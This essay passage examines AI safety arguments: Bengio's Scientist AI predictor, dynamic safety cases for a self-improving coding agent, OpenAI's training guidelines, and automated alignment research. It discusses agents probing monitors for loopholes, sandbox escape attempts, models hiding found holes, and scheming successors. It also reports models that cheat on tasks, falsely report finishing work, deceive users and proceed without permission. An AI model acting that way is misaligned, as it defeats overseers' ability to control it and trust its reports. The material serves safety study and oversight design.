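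The argument also depends on the predictor understanding questions about facts in fields where its data consist almost entirely of claims. Bengio and colleagues expect this because one fact can explain many claims, and because statements of fact and claims use the same words. They suggest testing whether answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question, but they report no such tests.

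### The argument for safety

The safety argument concerns predictors that are still imperfect. It counts a predictor as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. It has three steps:

1. Serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes, because the guardrail has to misjudge a long series of answers.
2. Among randomly initialised predictors with about the same loss, very few make the right combination of mistakes.
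3. Training never rewards consequences, so it has no direct reason to favour those few.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the second step with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each, for a total of 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

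They group predictors into bands of similar loss. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. Their theorem states that, at every step of training:

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion, the bound is 1 and gives no protection. The proof is short because the limit holds in every band and therefore on average across them. The hard part is showing that *C* × *R* is small.

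The chatbot calculation does little to show this, because a neural network that wrongly learns to trust calm, friendly language could approve all 10,000 messages through that one fault. Bengio and colleagues call the calculation illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

Developers also cannot easily measure *R*, because a random network almost never has a low loss. They could sample billions without finding one as accurate as a trained predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can directly compute *R* or *C* in practice, and they propose searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss. Such a search could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

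They also argue that training penalizes deception, because questions about harm must receive a minimum share of the training weight. The penalty could still be tiny. If these questions get 1% of the weight and a harmful plan depends on 10,000 of the 10 billion questions about harm, those 10,000 carry only one part in 100 million of the total weight. The argument therefore depends mainly on dangerous predictors being rare.

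| Claim or condition | Status |
|---|---|
| Pₙ is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| *Q* rarely shows confidence that Pₙ doesn't share | Proved, if *Q* converges to Pₙ |
| *Q* converges to Pₙ on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| The possible causal models include a correct one, and the data reveal enough about it | Assumed, with informal support |
| Factual questions keep their intended meaning | Argued |
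| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R* | Proved, if *C* is finite |
| *R* and *C* are small | Argued |
| Training is consequence-invariant | Required of the design |
| Nobody has engineered the prior or the data to cause harm | Assumed |
| A guardrail based on Pₙ itself would be safe over a whole deployment | Assumed |

The 2026 paper reports no measurements of these assumptions. The last one matters because small risks can build up. If each released answer added 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, and these increases added up, the odds would be about 22,000 times higher after 1,000 answers. A harm that began with a probability of one in a million would then have a probability of about 2%.

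Bengio and colleagues limit their claim to hidden goals that arise in the predictor. The claim doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, adversarial questions, groups of interacting predictors, or agents built around a predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, likewise says the argument is not an absolute guarantee.

### Objections to the proposal

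*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design avoids this problem because its predictor has to model the effects of its own answers.

A harder technical problem is that the predictor might encode beliefs that never appear in its answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to state its hypotheses in words, and that the predictor's probabilities for them feed into the final answer. They accept that this only partly solves the problem, because a network might represent things it can't put into words. They argue that a hidden goal would still need a coordinated pattern of wrong answers to do harm, so their argument again depends on the claim that such patterns are rare.

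Developers can't save money by adapting an existing language model, because the predictor has to start from random weights. Bengio and colleagues expect that the predictor could match a language model's predictive ability with the same kind of network, data and computing power, but they haven't tested this. They also list requirements for contextualisation without supplying a finished method. One objection is that companies with agents would outcompete a system that only predicts. Bengio and colleagues reply that separate, auditable code can search, use tools and take actions while the predictor stays neutral.

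The forum post's other main objection is that Bengio has not thought through what would happen if he succeeded, and that Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agents. The reply about separate code only partly answers this, because the resulting system would be an agent, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Timing may be the most serious practical problem. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with much still to do. If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, the systems that Scientist AI is supposed to judge may arrive before it is ready.

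### Retraining the predictor

Bengio and colleagues allow developers to retrain the predictor on a larger dataset that includes what happened after deployment, added as ordinary records. If the new training run starts from random weights and meets the same conditions, the theorem applies again. If the bound is one in a million per run, the chance that any of 1,000 runs produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 1,000. But *R* and *C* may change with the data and the network, so each run needs its own argument that they are small.

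Continuing from the old weights is riskier because *R* would then describe previously trained predictors, and the argument that random networks rarely contain a coordinated pattern of mistakes would no longer apply. The safety argument would not cover a predictor that learned continuously from the results of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that such learning brings back the pressure to influence events, which their design tries to remove.

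### Designing a successor

Bengio and colleagues forbid selecting a predictor during training for its expected consequences, even when the aim is to avoid harm, because this could favour a predictor that is good at appearing harmless. For example, developers may not have the current predictor estimate how much harm each of several candidate successors would cause and then keep the one with the lowest estimate.

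The more candidates developers choose among, the greater the chance of choosing a dangerous one can be. If each candidate has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, choosing among ten raises the limit to one in 100,000, and choosing among a million leaves no limit. The paper allows developers to compare candidates by their loss on a fixed dataset instead. But if the successor has a new training objective or learning procedure, they have to make the whole safety argument again.

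In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio argued that frontier AI development is on a dangerously shaky path. His criticism of present models is also a reason not to let them build their successors. A model with goals that its answers don't reveal could pass them on through the training data, reward code or tests it writes for the next model. The same problem could affect Scientist AI if its developers used a present language model to contextualise the data, since the safety argument assumes that nobody has engineered those data to cause harm.

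### Putting the predictor in an agent

A predictor with no goals can still make unintentional mistakes, and an agent it monitors may look for them. LawZero promotes Scientist AI for this kind of monitoring, calling it "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems" in a press release. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 10,000. If the mistakes are independent, an agent that tries 10,000 different harmful proposals has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The agent would then supply the coordination that the theorem treats as rare in the predictor. The 2024 paper lists as an open problem how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

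A developer could limit the number of proposals and refer repeated refusals to a person. If the agent can update itself, the guardrail's code and threshold must also stay out of its reach, like any other gate.

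## Safety cases that are renewed as the system changes

Developers who can't prove that a self-improving agent is safe can still write a safety case explaining why they believe it is safe, and invite others to find the flaws. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have historically used such cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI systems should also be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

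A safety case describes one version of a system. A self-improving agent replaces that version with every update, so its developers have to keep renewing the case.

### A safety case for one update

A safety case contains a claim, an argument for it, evidence supporting the argument, and assumptions. Suppose the coding agent is about to receive its 41st update, a new set of instructions for organising its work. Its developers claim there is less than a 1% chance that it will change any file outside its repository over the next 1,000 jobs.

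They argue that three things would have to go wrong together. The agent would have to attempt such a change, the sandbox would have to let it through, and a monitoring program would have to miss it. They have evidence about each:

- The updated agent made no attempt in 3,000 trial jobs. By the 3/*n* rule, it makes at most about one attempt per 1,000 jobs.
- Testers tried to break out of the sandbox 300 times and always failed, so by the same rule at most about 1% of attempts should succeed.
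- The monitor caught 95 of 100 planted attempts, so it misses about 5%.

At these rates, the chance of an outside change in 1,000 jobs is at most about 1 in 2,000, well below the limit. But multiplying the rates assumes that the sandbox and the monitor fail independently. The developers also assume that real jobs resemble the trial jobs, that the agent doesn't behave better when it recognises a test, and that it is no better than the testers at finding holes.

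Update 42 then teaches the agent to keep trying when something blocks it, which helps it fix difficult bugs. It might change the figures like this:

| | After update 41 | After update 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per 1,000 jobs | At most 1 | 20 |
| Attempts that get through the sandbox | At most 1% | 20% |
| Attempts that the monitor misses | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an outside change in 1,000 jobs | 0.05% | 18% |

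The old safety case no longer holds, even though the sandbox and monitor have not changed, because its evidence came from an agent that gave up easily. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem. The company gave some staff access to a model trained for very long tasks, and the model's persistence led to failures that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access with closer monitoring.

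### Indicators that trigger a review

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases" to keep safety cases current as systems change. Developers attach measurable indicators to the claims in a case. When an indicator moves outside its agreed limits, they review the claims that depend on it.

The coding agent's developers might count its attempts to make changes outside the repository and pause it at the third. With update 42 installed, the third attempt would come after about 150 jobs. By then there would be a 3% chance that a harmful change had got through, which is much lower than 18% but still three times the limit in the claim. To stay within the limit, the developers would have to test update 42 before installing it.

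An indicator also misses whatever nobody chose to measure, such as insecure patches inside the agent's own repository.

OpenAI already uses triggers of this kind. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated investigators examine suspicious activity by its more capable models during training and evaluations that involve tools. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the activity looks like a serious security violation, staff should pause it unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under these limits, a model could continue for up to an hour after a concern surfaces. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

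### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes another approach to changes in medical devices that learn from data. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

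For example, a plan for software that finds tumours in scans might allow retraining on images from two new scanners, as long as the software still finds 95% of the tumours in a test set. Using the software to diagnose a different disease would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

This works because the manufacturer can say what it expects to change. The developers of an open-ended learner can't do so for long, because such a system will always go on to produce something less predictable. They could define the permitted changes more broadly, perhaps as any new tool that passes the existing tests, but those tests would then have to catch dangers that nobody had in mind when choosing them. If they kept the list of permitted changes narrow, the agent would have to stop for a new review whenever it found a kind of improvement they had not foreseen.

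People also choose the changes to a medical device, whereas a self-improving agent proposes its own. An agent that benefits when its updates are accepted might learn to make a harmful change fit the wording of the list.

A plan could still cover routine changes. The coding agent's developers might approve in advance further training on the same kinds of bug, but require a new safety case for any new tool or learning procedure. Someone other than the agent would have to decide which updates count as routine, because that decision is part of the gate.

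### What OpenAI asks for before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard because complex behaviour emerges at each new level of AI capability.

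The guidelines ask for evidence in three areas, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises:

- Alignment: people and AI agents check the training data for tasks that reward cheating. Developers measure how often the model recognises a test and set levels that block further progress. Automated graders can't see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions.
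- Containment: developers use models from the training run itself to attack the sandbox and every service that the model could reach. They keep records of the agents' activity in storage that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring: a live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person on call, and can pause the run automatically.

Using the newest models to attack the sandbox addresses a weakness in the coding agent's safety case, which is that the testers might be worse than the agent at finding holes. However, a model could leave a hole it found unreported so that it could escape through it later.

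*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would approve a safety case. A second person writes a "dissent report" that looks for gaps and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a problem such as a newly discovered security hole might invalidate the case, a prepared plan for pausing all the affected training takes effect. This is the review trigger of a dynamic safety case, although someone has to notice the problem first.

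Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the full list would greatly improve on current practice, but in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* he doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants any attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident, even if the safeguards stop it. In the coding agent's case, for example, a developer who counted only successful escapes might miss a rise in attempts from one to 20 per 1,000 jobs.

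The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. An agent that rewrites its own prompts and tools during deployment could change substantially without a new training run, so the guidelines would not require a new safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company also monitored all internal uses that involved tools. This monitoring would help detect the effects of changes an agent made to itself, but the two reviews would not assess each change before it took effect.

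### Anthropic's report and OpenAI's outside assessors

In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, saw no need to pause work on its most capable models if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

The companies had different models and evidence, so both could have been right. But Anthropic's conclusion depends on people carrying out the safeguards, and the accidental internet access in its tests shows how that can fail. A safety case should therefore include evidence that staff follow its procedures.

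Outsiders also need enough access to check the evidence. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models during training and internal use. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the work planned by one of them, Apollo Research, which will put six people inside the company for four months. They will examine four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to undermine their developers' intentions.
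2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not produce such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The fourth claim supports the third. If monitors couldn't detect the reasoning, finding no attempts in the records would be weaker evidence that none had occurred.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Zvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

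OpenAI had a candidate to follow GPT-6 Astra within a month of releasing it. At that pace, a four-month assessment could describe a system that the company has already replaced.

### The case for automating safety research

If successor systems arrive faster than people can assess them, developers may have to let AI do more of the assessment. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that about 100 full-time researchers worked on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model. That number had grown sixfold by 2025, but most AI research still aimed to make systems more capable or cheaper. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks there is no better option than automated safety research if progress speeds up.

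Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, makes a more hopeful argument. He says people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. That model can then work on aligning a superhuman AI, which he considers a much harder task.

Early experiments show that AI can help with problems that researchers know how to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested automated researchers on ten such failures, using public benchmarks and automated auditing tools. The paper warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. It also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which matters for a system that keeps changing.

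Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, supports automating alignment research but points out a circular problem. An AI with enough capability and power to help substantially could also disempower people, so it must already be quite well aligned before developers can use it safely. The researchers whom the publication Transformer interviewed didn't know of any public benchmark for deciding whether a model is ready for this work, or any agreement on what would be good enough.

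### When AI assesses its own successor

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines what might go wrong even if the AI researchers are not trying to sabotage the work. All four authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

In one plan, people first establish that Agent 0 is not scheming, meaning that it doesn't covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. Agent 0 then helps people produce an "overall safety assessment" of Agent 1, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, Agent 1 helps to assess Agent 2, and so on. The assessment can take forms such as a safety case or a risk report.

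The assessment of Agent 1 must also show that people will be able to judge Agent 1's research, because otherwise they would have no good basis for trusting what it finds about Agent 2. A mistake at one step can therefore weaken every later assessment.

Bowkis and colleagues focus on two judgements that people find hard to check. The first is how much an honesty test or an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a powerful AI, since researchers can't safely release that AI into a dangerous situation to see what it does. The second is how to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same error.

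In one of their examples, Agent *N* writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming before the papers was 20%. Each paper reports a test that an honest agent always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.02%.

But the papers may all assume the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, every agent passes every test. Ten passes then leave a 2.5% chance that the agent is scheming, about 100 times as high as if the theory were certain to be right. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce that chance.

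Human researchers make shared mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why those of AI researchers could be harder to find:

- Training rewards research that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss.
- AI makes mistakes that people don't expect. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the tested model that it is taking a test.
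- Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so ten copies may all overlook the same flaw.
- AI can produce more research than people have time to read carefully.
- Some arguments about superhuman AI may be too difficult for people to follow.

Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reports finishing such a task in 29% of samples. People can catch many of these errors today, partly because they know the tasks are impossible, but they won't know whether an open research question can be solved.

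### Ways to make automated research easier to check

One remedy is to train agents on questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before designing new ones. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will learn to predict a poor measure. And developers who can't judge the new tests can't tell whether the skill has carried over.

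Another remedy is scalable oversight, which breaks a difficult judgement into parts that people can check. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue about a claim until the dispute narrows to one step that a person can judge. This suits an argument in which each step follows from the last. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain pieces of evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues find that existing methods don't handle the errors those pieces share. In the example above, a person could check all ten papers correctly and still reach an estimate 100 times too low.

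Bowkis and colleagues suggest several experiments. One team could have an agent hide errors in a set of research papers while another team, also helped by AI, tries to find them. Researchers could also give agents the records of a finished project whose results the agents haven't seen, then compare their conclusions with those results. These experiments would at least show how often a particular review process fails.

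Another suggestion is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to examine. Developers would test the condensed version by checking whether another agent could use it to predict the original conclusions. But if the original studies shared a false assumption, the condensed version could reproduce it.

Scientists usually correct mistakes through repeated trials, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't do this safely, because a single overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model is a partial counterexample, since limited use exposed the failures in time to fix them. This supports gradual release for failures that appear early and do little damage, but it doesn't help with a system that behaves well until it can do serious harm.

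### A substitute for proof or a record of confidence

Supporters of safety cases can point out that high-risk industries have always operated without a complete proof of safety. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches before resigning, wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he calls for layers of safeguards so that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe.

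A safety case can make such a system easier to criticise. A critic of the coding agent's case can ask whether the testers were skilled enough to justify the 1% figure for the sandbox. Without the case, people outside the team might not know that the developers were relying on that figure.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it deceived users more than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead without permission. The cancellation is good evidence that the company will act on some bad results, but not that its tests would reveal every problem that should stop a release.

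Sceptics can reply that a safety case may record only how confident its authors are. The company developing the system usually writes and approves the case, and it keeps much of the evidence confidential. Robinson himself argues that current tests can't guarantee safe behaviour after deployment, and that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and learning from the results "guarantees periodic failures".

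The comparison with aviation also has limits. Engineers can measure how often an aircraft part fails under known conditions, and the part won't behave differently because it is being inspected, as an AI system might. Testers can count failures of a sandbox or monitor in a similar way, so a safety case can offer useful evidence about containment. Its evidence about alignment is much weaker, because nobody knows how well the available tests predict what a more capable successor will do.

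### Calls to limit self-improvement

*We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) calls on countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. Brakel is policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. He cites the same appeal by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. He also wants binding independent oversight and investment in hardware that could help verify an agreement that includes both China and the United States.

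OpenAI accepts a narrower limit than Brakel proposes. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI's limit would let AI do a growing share of the research as long as people kept control, while Brakel's would restrict some of that work now.

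Either limit needs a test for when to lift it. If the company that wants to continue also judges its own safety case, the limit may have little effect. Without an agreed standard of evidence, a limit that lasts until the research is complete could last indefinitely.

Regulators would also have to decide which activities the limit covers, because companies use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, began a series on this problem in December 2026. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. A coding agent that suggests a faster test for a person to approve might count as routine, but one that rewrites its own learning procedure overnight probably shouldn't.
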